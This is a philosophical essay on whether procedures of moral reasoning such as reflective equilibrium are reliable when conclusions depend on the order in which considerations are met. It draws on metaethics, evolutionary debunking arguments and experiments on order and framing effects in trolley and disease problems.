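# How far procedures of moral reasoning can be trusted when values depend on the path taken

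## What it means for moral reasoning to be reliable

A procedure of moral reasoning is a repeatable way for a person or group to revise their moral views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the dominant procedure in moral and political philosophy is the search for reflective equilibrium. Rawls (1999) named it in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. A reasoner adjusts general principles to fit judgments about cases, and the judgments to fit the principles, until the two agree. The equilibrium is "wide" if the reasoner has also weighed rival arguments and background theories from fields such as psychology or economics. The reasoner usually starts from considered judgments, which are moral judgments made calmly, with adequate information and without a personal stake. Another procedure is to ask what a person would conclude through idealised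 deliberation, which is reasoning under improved conditions such as full information or unlimited time. Groups also discuss moral questions and vote on them.

Whether any of these leads to correct values is partly a question for ethics and partly one for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A difficulty for all of them is that the order in which a reasoner encounters considerations can change the reasoner's conclusions.

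### Two readers

Suppose Anna and Ben begin with the same moral views. Both care about how much people suffer in total, and both think there are things one may not do to a person even to benefit others more. They read the same two books in different orders. In one, the author argues that our horror at sacrificing individuals is left over from life in small bands and that only the totals deserve weight. In the other, the author works through dozens of cases in which adding up small benefits would permit something dreadful. Anna reads the evolutionary book first, so by the time she reaches the cases she has learned to discount the horror she feels at them. Ben reads the cases first and builds his reactions into a principle. The evolutionary argument then fails to move him, since it would discredit convictions for which he can now give reasons. When asked a year later, Anna says a government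 may ruin a few people to bring modest gains to millions, and Ben says it may not.

This is path dependence, in which the end point varies with the order of considerations, or with choices the procedure leaves open, even though the starting point and the total set of considerations are the same. The first book altered the reader's standards, the rules and sensibilities by which a person tells good moral reasoning from bad, and the reader then judged the second book by the altered standards. Psychologists study a simpler phenomenon called order effects, which are changes in judgment that come only from the sequence in which an experimenter presents the cases. An order effect can start two reasoners down different paths, and so can an open choice, such as whether to give up the principle or the judgment when they clash.

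Clara, a third reader, grew up thinking that individuals have claims no total can override. She reads the books in Anna's order but finishes where Ben did. This is starting-point dependence, because she and Anna reach different conclusions from different initial views. Disagreement can also come from plain error. If Ben had misread a crucial chapter, Anna could show him the page, and he would change his mind by his own standards. She can't do this in the original story, because Ben has read everything correctly and knows all that she knows. Real disagreements will usually mix path dependence, starting-point dependence and error. If someone has come to treat the consequences of an early mistake as principles, the result may look, years later, exactly like genuine path dependence.

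A procedure of moral reasoning is reliable to the extent that it tends to give correct answers across the questions and conditions in which people use it. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) use the word in much the same way in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. They add that how much unreliability is too much depends on the stakes, since an error rate that nobody minds in small matters may be intolerable where a mistake can break up a family or a society. This definition depends on what makes an answer correct, and philosophers disagree about that.

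### What could make a moral answer correct

Moral realists, in the sense most relevant here, hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines realism more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Only some versions add independence.) If moral truths are independent in this way, a procedure of moral reasoning is like a thermometer, and its reliability is how often its conclusions match moral truths that held before anyone reasoned about them.

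Disagreement does not by itself refute realism. Realists can explain it by saying that people differ over non-moral facts, that emotion and interest distort their views, or that they are answering different questions. None of these easily explains the disagreement between Anna and Ben, who have the same facts, have no stake in the matter, and are answering the same question. A realist can add reading order to the list of distorting influences. That is probably the right reply, but everybody reads in some order, so everybody's views could be distorted in this way.

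The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes constructivism as the view that whatever moral truths there are depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Christine Korsgaard, a leading defender of the view, distinguishes "substantive" realists, who think some procedures are correct because they track independent moral facts, from "procedural" realists like herself, who think moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Rawls also gave procedure this role in his account of justice, holding that the principles people would choose for their society in an imagined "original position" determine the moral facts. In a 1980 lecture quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, he wrote that apart from the procedure for constructing the principles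 "there are no moral facts".

If the correct moral answer is whatever the favoured procedure yields, the procedure itself cannot be wrong. But people carry it out badly, in a hurry or with half the relevant arguments, so one can still ask how reliably they reach the conclusions it would yield if followed properly. One can also ask why this procedure has authority rather than another. Korsgaard argues that its principles are built into rational agency, so nobody who acts for reasons can coherently reject them. Some of her critics reply that her argument works only if one already grants, as a realist would, that humanity has value. Measuring accuracy could not settle this open dispute, because accuracy can be measured only against a standard that is already accepted.

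According to idealising subjectivism, the personal counterpart, what is valuable for Anna is whatever an idealised version of her would value. She can therefore be wrong about her own values. If she has given ten years to a movement whose leader is a fraud, her devotion does not settle whether the movement was worth it to her, because a better-informed Anna would have recognised the fraud. Critics doubt that Anna has a single idealised self, and the two books give a reason for that doubt. Ben's conclusions are no longer a problem, since his values may simply differ from hers. But an Anna who had read the books in the other order would want different things, despite having the same past and the same information.

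### Cakes, trials and bets

Rawls distinguished kinds of procedure in his work on the just distribution of goods, and the distinction also applies to moral reasoning. A perfect procedure has a criterion for the right outcome that is independent of the procedure, and a sure way of reaching that outcome. His example is a cake that several people should share equally. The person who cuts it takes the last piece, so he cuts equal slices to get as much as he can. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure. It also has an independent criterion, that the court should convict the defendant only if he committed the offence, but no feasible rules of evidence guarantee that result. An innocent person may go to prison even if everyone in the courtroom did their job.

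Gambling is an example of a pure procedure. If people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the distribution of cash at the end is fair, whatever it is. There is no further criterion to check it against.

A realist has to treat moral reasoning as something like a trial. Rawls thought perfect procedures were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest, and it is hard to think of a moral equivalent of the cake rule. Constructivists treat moral reasoning as only partly like betting. Any division of the players' original money could result from some series of fair bets, and whichever division resulted would be fair, so path dependence does no harm in a casino. If moral reasoning worked the same way, Anna and Ben would both be correct because each had followed the procedure honestly, and neither would have reason to worry about the other's conclusion.

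Rawls held, however, that a pure procedure makes an outcome fair only if somebody actually carries it out. Nobody can defend a distribution on the ground that fair bets could have produced it, because fair bets could have produced nearly any distribution. But constructivists and idealising subjectivists mostly appeal to reasoning that nobody has carried out or ever will. What a person would conclude under ideal conditions can serve as a standard only if the person would reach a single conclusion. If the conclusion depends on the order in which the person takes up the considerations, someone has to specify an order and defend that choice. Path dependence is therefore a serious problem for hypothetical reasoning, although it is harmless in real betting.

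One solution is to count an answer as correct only if every acceptable order would yield it, and to accept that other questions have no correct answer. How serious a drawback this is depends on how many such questions there are. Anna and Ben's question of whether the government may ruin the few would be one of them.

The betting example also shows what a good answer to the question of authority would look like. One can check whether the bets had zero expected gain and whether the players joined freely without knowing who won. This is an independent check, meaning that its result does not depend on the judgments or standards being tested. Self-endorsement, where the values a procedure produces lead the reasoner to approve of that procedure, is a poor substitute because it is far too easy to get. For example, Anna is glad that she read about evolution first because it kept her from taking the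 cases at face value, but Ben is just as glad that the cases came first.

### A limit on accuracy

Where questions have one right answer each, path dependence puts an upper limit on how reliable a procedure can be. If someone gives incompatible answers to what is morally the same question, at least one answer is wrong, even if we don't know which. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, and McDonald and colleagues both rely on this observation.

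Take a large set of questions and two orders in which a reasoner might meet the relevant considerations, each order equally likely. Let d be the share of questions on which the two orders lead to contrary verdicts. On those questions at most one of the two verdicts is right, so average accuracy there is at most one half. On the remaining share, 1 − d, the verdicts agree, and at best they are all right. Hence

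average accuracy ≤ (1 − d) × 1 + d × ½ = 1 − d/2.

If d = 0.2, the two orders agree on 80 of 100 questions and conflict on the other 20. All 160 verdicts on the stable questions could be right, but at most 20 of the 40 verdicts on the others could be, because two conflicting verdicts can't both be right. So at most 180 of the 200 verdicts are right, or 0.9.

The figure is a ceiling, and actual reliability may be far lower. If the reasoner is right on only 60 per cent of the stable questions, the limit drops to 0.48 + 0.1 = 0.58. The figure is also an average over both orders. One order might be right on all twenty disputed questions and the other on none, and a person who has been through only one of them cannot tell which one it was. The orders also need not be equally likely. If the more common order occurs with probability p, the ceiling becomes 1 − d(1 − p), which is 0.98 for d = 0.2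 and p = 0.9, so a rare order that leads to unusual conclusions has little effect on the average.

A ceiling of 0.9 is not very bad by the standards of this debate. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose sceptical argument Demaree-Cotton examines, suggests that a belief loses its justification when it is reasonable to put the probability of error as high as 0.45. Path dependence alone would guarantee that much error only if d reached 0.9. But the ceiling is an average across questions. On any question whose answer is known to flip, the procedure is right at most half the time, and Demaree-Cotton accepts that such an error rate is too high. It therefore seems more useful to find out which questions flip than to compute d for the whole of morality.

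It is hard to measure how often the order of cases determines a person's moral judgment. Demaree-Cotton discusses an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which a man selling a car lies about a likely defect. Participants rated the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88 per cent rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger; when the friend came first, 66 per cent did. Demaree-Cotton reads the gap as a 22 per cent chance that the order determined a given participant's judgment. McDonald and colleagues object that the difference between two groups does not show how individuals in them differ. The objection holds, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Up to 12 per cent might have switched against the trend if 34 per cent switched with it, so the order could have determined the judgments of anywhere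 from 22 to 46 per cent of participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups cannot settle how large such effects are, so they tested the same people under different presentations.

Even if a careful study found d = 0, this would prove nothing about accuracy. Suppose neither book discusses animals, and Anna and Ben have always ignored them too. The two reading orders would then give the same verdict on every question about the treatment of animals, and every verdict could be wrong. Convergence means that different paths or different reasoners arrive at the same view, or at least at more similar views than they began with. It is evidence of truth only to the extent that the paths could have gone wrong separately, and two orderings of the same books share all the books' omissions.

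Convergence counts for more if agreement is part of the aim, as it was for Rawls, who wanted a conception of justice that citizens could hold in common but saw that he might not get one. He asks whether a reflective equilibrium exists and whether it is unique, and he allows that the judgments we begin from, or "the course of reflection itself", may affect where we end up. These are starting-point dependence and path dependence, though he does not use the terms. He then sets the questions aside as beyond our reach and assumes that people's principles will be roughly the same or will divide along a few familiar lines. Nobody could check that assumption when he made it, but the questions are less far beyond reach now that researchers can simulate the process on a computer.

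Without a simulation of herself to consult, Anna can still learn from meeting Ben that reading the same books in the other order would probably have left her with his views. This is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether her reasoning was sound but not directly on what governments may do to the few. To use it, she has to answer two practical questions. The first is which procedure to use, given that each can lead to different conclusions. The second is how to tell that a procedure she has followed has failed, when it has also changed the standards she would use to judge it.

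## Choosing and testing the judgments one starts from

Every procedure for revising moral views starts from views someone already holds. If those views are bad, careful reasoning may only make them consistent. So before using any procedure, a reasoner has to choose which judgments to start from, and should ideally check whether they are trustworthy.

### Which judgments to let in

The most permissive policy is to start from all of one's judgments. The philosopher David Lewis held that our intuitions and our philosophical theories are all simply opinions, and that a reasonable goal is to bring them into equilibrium. In his view, a theory has not settled anything if its own author can't believe it once the seminar is over. This policy has the advantage that reasoners discard no opinion before seeing what it conflicts with, but it also admits opinions that people formed while frightened or bribed.

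Rawls starts only from considered judgments. By that standard, a landlord's view of rent control is suspect because he stands to lose money, and a father's view of sentencing is suspect in the hour after a drunk driver has injured his daughter. An advantage of this filter is that we can apply it without settling a moral question, since we also distrust ignorant, distraught and self-interested people about tax law and football.

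Rawls also discards judgments in which the person has little confidence, and this is harder to defend. Joseph Raz objected that if the aim is to describe someone's moral capacity, leaving out some of the judgments it produces defeats that aim, and that weak judgments will probably lose out during reflection anyway. Carl Knight gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who feels only a faint pull towards equality and liberty. Filtering by confidence would remove the judgments that might have corrected the rest. T. M. Scanlon defends a milder version of the filter as a practical compromise, since nobody can account for every judgment at once.

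The strictest proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, is to start only from judgments that the person is justified in holding. A modest version would exclude contradictions and judgments that rest on factual mistakes, while an ambitious one would exclude every belief that lacks adequate warrant. Gerald Gaus calls clearly unjustified beliefs liabilities, and including one could lead a person to revise sound beliefs to fit it. Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly reject the restriction because they expect reflection to work out, among other things, what counts as justified.

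The choice of filter for starting judgments matters because reflection cannot always remove a bad one once it is admitted. An early judgment can shape a principle that the reasoner then uses to dismiss a later judgment. The level of confidence required of a starting judgment is therefore one of the open choices that can produce path dependence.

### Firm belief and credibility

Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the strength of a person's initial moral beliefs corresponds to their credibility. A set of such beliefs might be perfectly coherent and still be fiction. Kelly and McGrath (2010) strengthen the point with an extreme example, the judgment that people ought to kill at random. A man could hold it while well informed, calm, free of any personal stake and entirely sure of himself. It would then meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment,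 and if the man refused to give it up, he would have to adjust his principles to fit it.

Scanlon answers that the critics look at the inputs and neglect the process, in which the reasoner learns more about the judgments and may modify them after seeing which principles would account for them. Someone who has weighed rival principles and arguments usually has a more credible view than someone with contradictory opinions about a few cases. Scanlon also denies that every conscientious reasoner ends up justified, so one can grant that the killer followed the steps and still reject his principles. Knight compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism, who may follow all the usual procedures and still publish nonsense without anyone blaming the scientific method.

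This is fair, since no procedure can guard against a user who refuses to give something up. But the creationist has to explain away the fossils, and his colleagues can point to them without sharing any of his theology. It is not clear what anyone could point to in the killer's case, because he already knows that his victims suffer. His critics can only set other moral judgments against his, and Brandt's question applies to those too.

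### Calibrating without a second instrument

In a 1998 essay on reflective equilibrium, the philosopher Robert Cummins described this difficulty as a problem of calibration. Before trusting a telescope's image of the Moon, an astronomer could point the telescope at a distant tower, then walk to the tower and compare. Calibration of this kind requires access to the object without the instrument. To calibrate moral intuition, we would need access to moral truths without using moral intuition. We cannot calibrate our intuitions if we lack that access, and if we had it, we could use it directly and would not need them. Cummins concluded that intuition is useless as evidence in either case, and he applied this conclusion to philosophical intuitions generally.

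The usual reply to Cummins is that the same reasoning would discredit perception. We can check sight against touch, but we can't check the senses as a whole from outside them, and hardly anyone gives up perception for that reason. The demand for fully independent calibration does seem too strong. But Cummins can answer that the senses agree with one another, and across people, far more than moral intuitions do, and that we use them to make predictions that soon turn out right or wrong. That record justifies some trust in perception, and we have no comparable record for moral intuition.

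A weaker test doesn't require knowing the truth. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault had to choose among kinds of thermometer without an independent measure of temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other, and judged mercury thermometers less reliable because their readings varied with the type of glass. Such disagreement showed that something besides temperature was affecting the readings, though agreement would not have proved them correct. Moral judgments can be tested in the same way, by checking whether they vary with something that everybody regards as morally irrelevant. Critics have looked for such influences in human evolution and in laboratory experiments.

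### Two arguments from evolution

Peter Singer's 2005 argument concerns two cases that also appear in most of the experiments. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man into its path. Singer reasons roughly as follows.

1. People tend to accept diverting the trolley and to condemn pushing the man, though in both cases one person dies and five live.
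2. Brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered up-close cases such as Push.
3. The explanation is evolutionary. For a very long time people could kill only at close quarters, and we have inherited a strong reaction to such killing. Killing by means of a railway switch has been possible for a century or two, which is too short a time for any inherited reaction to form.
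4. How long people have been able to kill in a given way makes no moral difference.
5. So the difference in our reactions is no evidence of a moral difference, and a method that gives such reactions a central role is mistaken.

The first of Anna's two books contains an argument of this kind. Folke Tersman replies that a person seeking wide reflective equilibrium can accommodate it, either by refusing to count such reactions as considered judgments or by admitting them and revising them later in the light of Singer's theory. Singer thinks a method that can accommodate any criticism is close to vacuous. Either way, someone still has to decide whether the argument is sound.

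Steps 3 and 4 are both open to doubt. Step 4 is itself a moral judgment, as Selim Berker pointed out in 2009, and no brain scan supports it. Anyone who accepts it relies on an intuition about what matters morally, so Singer has set one intuition against another rather than done without them. Later results only partly fit step 3. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman added a third case, Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever and the victim falls through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) reports their average badness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, as 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. About half of the gap between Push and Switch therefore remains when the killer uses a lever and touches nobody, and an inherited horror of hands-on killing does not explain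 that half. People may object to using a person as a tool, an objection that could have its own evolutionary history but would not be so obviously irrelevant.

Sharon Street's argument of 2006 has a much larger target.

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced the content of our evaluative judgments, for example the judgment that we should look after our children.
2. If there are moral truths independent of our attitudes, this influence either had some relation to them or had none.
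3. If it had none, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our judgments to match the truths, and most of them are probably wrong.
4. If it had some relation, the realist has to claim that ancestors who could detect moral truths left more descendants because of it.
5. There is a better explanation. People who judged that they should look after their children did look after them, and so left more descendants whether or not the judgment was true.
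6. So a realist has to accept either widespread moral error or a poor scientific hypothesis, and it is more reasonable to give up realism.

Street concludes that values depend on what we value, not that our judgments are mistaken. If so, the causal history of our judgments is much less alarming.

David Enoch defends realism by supposing that survival is, on the whole, a good thing. Selection pushed our ancestors to approve of whatever promoted survival, so many of their judgments were true even though nobody had detected any moral truths. Street finds this circular, because selection would have led us to believe that survival is good anyway. Katia Vavova replies that if we may not assume any moral claim, we have no idea what the moral truths are like, and so no reason to think that our judgments miss them. This seems right, and it limits the use of Street's argument. Her premises bear on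 nearly all moral judgments at once, so they offer little help in deciding which ones to start from. Singer's argument is more selective, and experiments are more selective still.

### Trolleys in both orders

In their first study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether professional philosophers, who deal with hypothetical moral cases for a living, would give steadier answers than other people. They gave pairs of such cases in varying order to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Some were trolley cases. Others compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, or snatching away a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one's own.

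Most respondents rated the trolley cases Switch and Push as equally good or bad, but more of them did so when Push came first. In *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, Schwitzgebel (2011) explains that people's view of pushing is fairly firm, while their view of switching is easier to shift. Many who condemn the push then rate the switch lower to match, but few who approve the switch then approve the push. The trolley percentages below are Schwitzgebel's, and the other figures come from Demaree-Cotton's tabulation of the same study.

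| Group | Rated Push and Switch alike (Switch first / Push first) | Rated taking and withholding a vest alike (taking first / withholding first) | Endorsed the doctrine of double effect (side-effect cases first / means cases first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% / 68% | 44% / 33% | 46% / 53% |
| Other academics | 55% / 71% | 42% / 23% | 51% / 55% |
| Philosophers | 54% / 73% | 38% / 25% | 62% / 46% |
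| Philosophy PhDs with competence in ethics | 50% / 75% | 38% / 17% | 59% / 40% |

The 91 respondents in the bottom row shifted at least as much as anyone else, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. The direction of the shift was also hard to guess. In a similar pair about taking or withholding oxygen, seeing the taking case first made philosophers less likely to rate the two alike (17 per cent, against 29 per cent in the other order). The vest cases showed the opposite effect. The effects on the drunk-driver cases were smaller, with shifts of 8 and 4 points across all respondents.

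The last column bears most directly on path dependence. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Push involves killing as a means and Switch involves killing as a side effect, so a person who rates the two alike has little reason to accept the doctrine. Of the philosophers who saw the side-effect cases first, 62 per cent later endorsed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw the means cases first. (The similar gap among the ethicists was not statistically significant.) It appears that the order of the cases changed the philosophers' judgments and that some then chose a principle to fit those judgments. A philosopher who adopted a principle this way might later apply it to other cases, such as decisions in hospitals or in war.

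A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found little support for that result. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields, and each judged Switch together with either Push or Drop. Order affected judgments of the cases as clearly as before. Respondents rated the badness of Switch at 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, and the share who rated it the same as Push rose from 24 to 45 per cent when Push came first. But order barely changed the philosophers' support for double effect, which 59 per cent endorsed after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing the other case first. Only 66 philosophers saw Push under conditions close to those of 2012 and had not heard of the earlier research, too few for a proper comparison.

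The 2015 study did find other signs that people's principles follow their judgments about cases. Among the non-philosophers, 60 per cent of those who had seen Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, against 50 per cent of those who had seen Drop. The doctrine does not distinguish between the two cases, since the bystander uses the victim as a means in both. The extra unpleasantness of pushing somebody seems to have made people more likely to endorse a principle that does not concern pushing. The evidence that the order of cases can affect a person's principles is therefore suggestive but mixed, while the evidence that it affects judgments about the cases is strong.

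The 2015 study also tested whether reflection would reduce the order effect. Half the participants were told to reflect, to consider arguments on both sides, and to think about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They then had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. Their median response times roughly doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds on the first case, but the order effect did not shrink. It was no smaller among the 77 per cent of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine, the 20 per cent who claimed expertise, or the 40 per cent who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Depending on the order of the cases, the share rating the two alike went from 26 to 56 per cent among professors specialising in ethics and from 42 to 52 per cent among the other philosophers, though that contrast could be due to chance.

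Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the wording of cases, using a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. A disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many would be saved, and others read how many would die. Of the philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 79 per cent under the "die" one. The figures for non-philosophers were 43 and 83 per cent.

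David Mandel has suggested that such choices might be rational if people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect whether it came first or second. But when participants went on to a second disaster with the opposite wording, their choices moved towards the pattern seen in the first.

### Objections to the experiments

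Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that participants in most of these studies answer after each case, so a changed answer to the second case might reflect ordinary learning from the first, which would be no cause for concern. Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything about trolley problems in half a minute that would justify a change of mind. He adds that the question about double effect came after all the cases, when everyone had seen the same material, so learning from one case before another cannot explain the shift in answers to that question. This second point would be decisive if the shift were well established, but it did not reappear in 2015. His reply therefore depends mostly on the first point, which is plausible enough for trained philosophers.

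Horne and Livengood also note that perception is subject to order effects, and nobody concludes that we should distrust our eyes. Schwitzgebel agrees that the mere existence of an order effect proves little and that what matters is how large and how common such effects are. He also agrees that one questionnaire is unlikely to change a philosopher's opinions permanently, but he worries that those opinions may shift from one occasion to the next.

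Regina Rini argues that the philosophers whose answers shifted with the order of the cases may never have formed a settled view. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should be able to remember her answer, whatever order the cases appear in. If Rini is right, this instability harms philosophy only if the same people also build theories on these intuitions. The 2015 study included questions about stability in response to this argument, but Rini does not take the answers at face value, since a professional may be reluctant to call her own opinions unstable. She would prefer to test philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their work and regard it as reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem, to change her verdict with the order of the cases. They say only that they have not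 yet found the level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

The results of a later preregistered experiment were slightly more favorable to the philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing, each in its own scenario. In one, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Half the participants read that the noise would result in the five being saved, and half that it would result in the fisherman being killed. Across the five scenarios together, framing affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant.

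When the wordings were analyzed separately, only the disease-type wording significantly affected the philosophers by the stricter of two criteria. The laypeople were also affected by the shark wording. Schwitzgebel asked whether the philosophers' apparent advantages would survive a correction for multiple comparisons, and Wiegmann answered that the advantage on the disease problem would, but not the one on the shark problem. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have a real advantage in some cases, but that nobody can tell which ones by reflection alone. This gives a philosopher little reason to rely on her training in general, though it remains possible to test whether it helps in particular cases.

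### How much of morality is unstable?

Demaree-Cotton thinks sceptics have inferred too quickly from framing effects that moral intuition is unreliable. They have to show that a change of order or wording is likely to alter people's answers often enough to make intuition unreliable. She surveyed the published experiments and found thirty significant effects. From these she estimated that, on average, about 80 per cent of participants would have given the same answer under the other order or wording. Only four effects implied a figure below 70 per cent. Three came from one study with 25 people in each order. The fourth came from changing the agent from "Jim" to "you", which may well be morally relevant.

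She adds that the experimenters chose strange dilemmas on which many people have no strong opinion. She expects weaker effects for everyday questions and for firm convictions, such as that torturing a child is wrong. This is a reasonable guess, which she says still needs testing. As the previous section explained, her way of reading the percentages probably understates how many individuals switch. She also worries that real life may contain several irrelevant influences at once. If three of them acted independently, each with a 20 per cent chance of deciding the answer, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. Nobody had studied such combinations when she wrote.

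The largest pooled estimate is for the effect of wording rather than order. McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found that switching between positive and negative descriptions moved the average response by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50) in studies that compared separate groups. Small studies with weak effects were scarcer than expected, and many results fell just inside the usual threshold for significance, a sign that journals or researchers had favoured positive findings. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.22. If answers to a question that divides people evenly reflect an underlying leaning with a normal distribution, an effect of 0.50 corresponds to a net shift of about 20 people in 100, and an effect of 0.22 to about 9 in 100.

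So the corrected figure is, if anything, milder than Demaree-Cotton's, though McDonald and colleagues present their results as bad news for moral intuition. Both sides should be careful with the figure because, in one breakdown of 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original disease problem and another 91 from close variants. Demaree-Cotton left that problem out of her own survey because participants choose which programme they favour, and that choice need not be a moral judgment. McDonald and colleagues have measured one famous effect very thoroughly, but their average is much weaker evidence about judgments on promises, punishment or the treatment of animals.

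In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) raises a different problem for Demaree-Cotton's defence. Even if framing rarely reverses an intuition, it can change how strong the intuition is. This matters for anyone who follows Rawls in keeping only confident judgments. A person might think an act wrong under either wording but feel sure of it under only one. The wording would then determine whether she keeps the judgment, even though her verdict stays the same.

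### Marking the judgments that flip

A reasoner can run a version of these experiments on herself. For each judgment she plans to use in support of a principle, she writes the case in at least two wordings and judges it both before and after the cases she means to compare it with. She records her confidence as well as her verdict. Imagining the other presentation is not enough, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to do that and their judgments shifted as much as everyone else's. In the 2015 study, 62 per cent of the philosophers already knew about framing, and the effect was no weaker among them. This counts against the claim, sometimes made by defenders of reflective equilibrium, that a reasoner who knows the psychology can compensate for order and framing effects.

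The two sittings should preferably be weeks apart, because the first answer tends to pull the second towards it. Even then, memory may make a judgment look more stable than it is. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had good reason to test the same people with different presentations, but a lone reasoner has only herself to test and knows what the test is for. Asking friends helps somewhat, but she would need roughly a hundred people for each order to have a good chance of detecting a shift from 45 to 65 per cent. For the standard cases, it is easier to consult the published results and assume that she is no exception.

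She should mark the exact claim that flips when the order or wording changes. In the trolley cases, "pushing the man is wrong" is fairly steady in either order, "diverting the trolley is acceptable" is less steady, and "the two are morally alike" is the least steady. A principle that needs only the first claim is therefore better supported than one that needs the comparison. Some flips also disappear when the case is described more fully. If the disease problem states both how many will live and how many will die under each programme, neither wording can influence her judgment without the other to counter it. Where the flip remains, further thought may show that one presentation brought out something relevant that the other hid, and she can then remove the mark.

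Passing the test is weak evidence for a judgment, since the man who thinks people ought to kill at random would presumably say so in either order. Failing is stronger evidence against a judgment, but discarding every judgment that fails would be a mistake because, as Raz and Knight argued about hesitant judgments, an unsteady judgment may still be right. The reasoner can keep it on the list, marked as having failed, and refuse to give up an unmarked judgment for a principle that rests mainly on marked ones.

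## Bringing judgments and principles into agreement

Once a reasoner has listed her starting judgments and marked the unsteady ones, she can look for principles that fit them. Suppose she thinks that a judge must not frame an innocent man to stop a riot, and that nobody may push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. She might try the principle that nobody may kill one person to save several. It accounts for both judgments and also applies to cases she had not considered, such as whether a surgeon may kill a patient for his organs. If a few of her other judgments don't fit, she adjusts them to fit and stops. She is then in narrow reflective equilibrium. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, compares principles reached this way to a grammar, which describes what a speaker can already do. The principles may describe her moral sense accurately even if it is bad.

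A wide equilibrium takes more work.

1. She compares her principle with its rivals, including some that fit her judgments badly, and studies the arguments for and against each.
2. She considers general devices for choosing principles, such as Rawls's original position, and asks whether she trusts any of them more than she trusts particular principles.
3. She checks the candidates against background theories, for instance about personal identity or how economies work.
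4. She revises whatever she now finds least convincing, which may be an original judgment, a principle or a background theory, and goes round again until everything fits.

New facts can also force a revision. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) introduces twelve papers on the method from the journal *Synthese*. In one, Manuel Cordes gives the example of the British rule against re-examining decided criminal cases. Once DNA testing existed, the rule clashed with people's convictions about particular cases and was abandoned.

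Rawls doubted that anyone could complete a wide equilibrium, and he compared his theory with only a few familiar rivals. A real reasoner therefore has to choose which arguments to consider, and when.

Philosophers also disagree about how freely a person may change her mind. Michael DePaul describes a conservative version of the method, in which she revises judgments only to remove conflicts among them and gives up whatever she was less committed to. He remarks that perhaps a machine could do that. He prefers a radical version, in which a new experience may change her view even if nothing was inconsistent before. Knight agrees, and recommends activities that offset the biases of one's upbringing, such as watching films about people whose lives are very different. The radical version is better at correcting bad starting judgments, but it probably also increases path dependence, because she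 has to watch the films in some order and each may change how she responds to the next.

### Counting a judgment only once

Background theories are supposed to give a principle new support. They cannot do this if the reasoner accepts them because of the same judgments that led her to the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives roughly this example. A man convinced that no one should be very badly off adopts a principle of justice to that effect. He then argues further that no one should be badly off except through their own free choices, and that no one is responsible for their choices because everything we do has prior causes. He concludes that no one should be very badly off.

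The second argument adds no support, although it appears to draw on the metaphysics of free will, because his only reason for denying responsibility is his conviction that no one should be very badly off. Without that conviction, he is left with the other premise, which allows people to be very badly off through their own choices.

Norman Daniels's independence constraint excludes such cases. It requires the judgments that support the background theories to differ, at least to some degree, from those that directly support the principle. If they were the same, a wide equilibrium would justify the principle no better than a narrow one.

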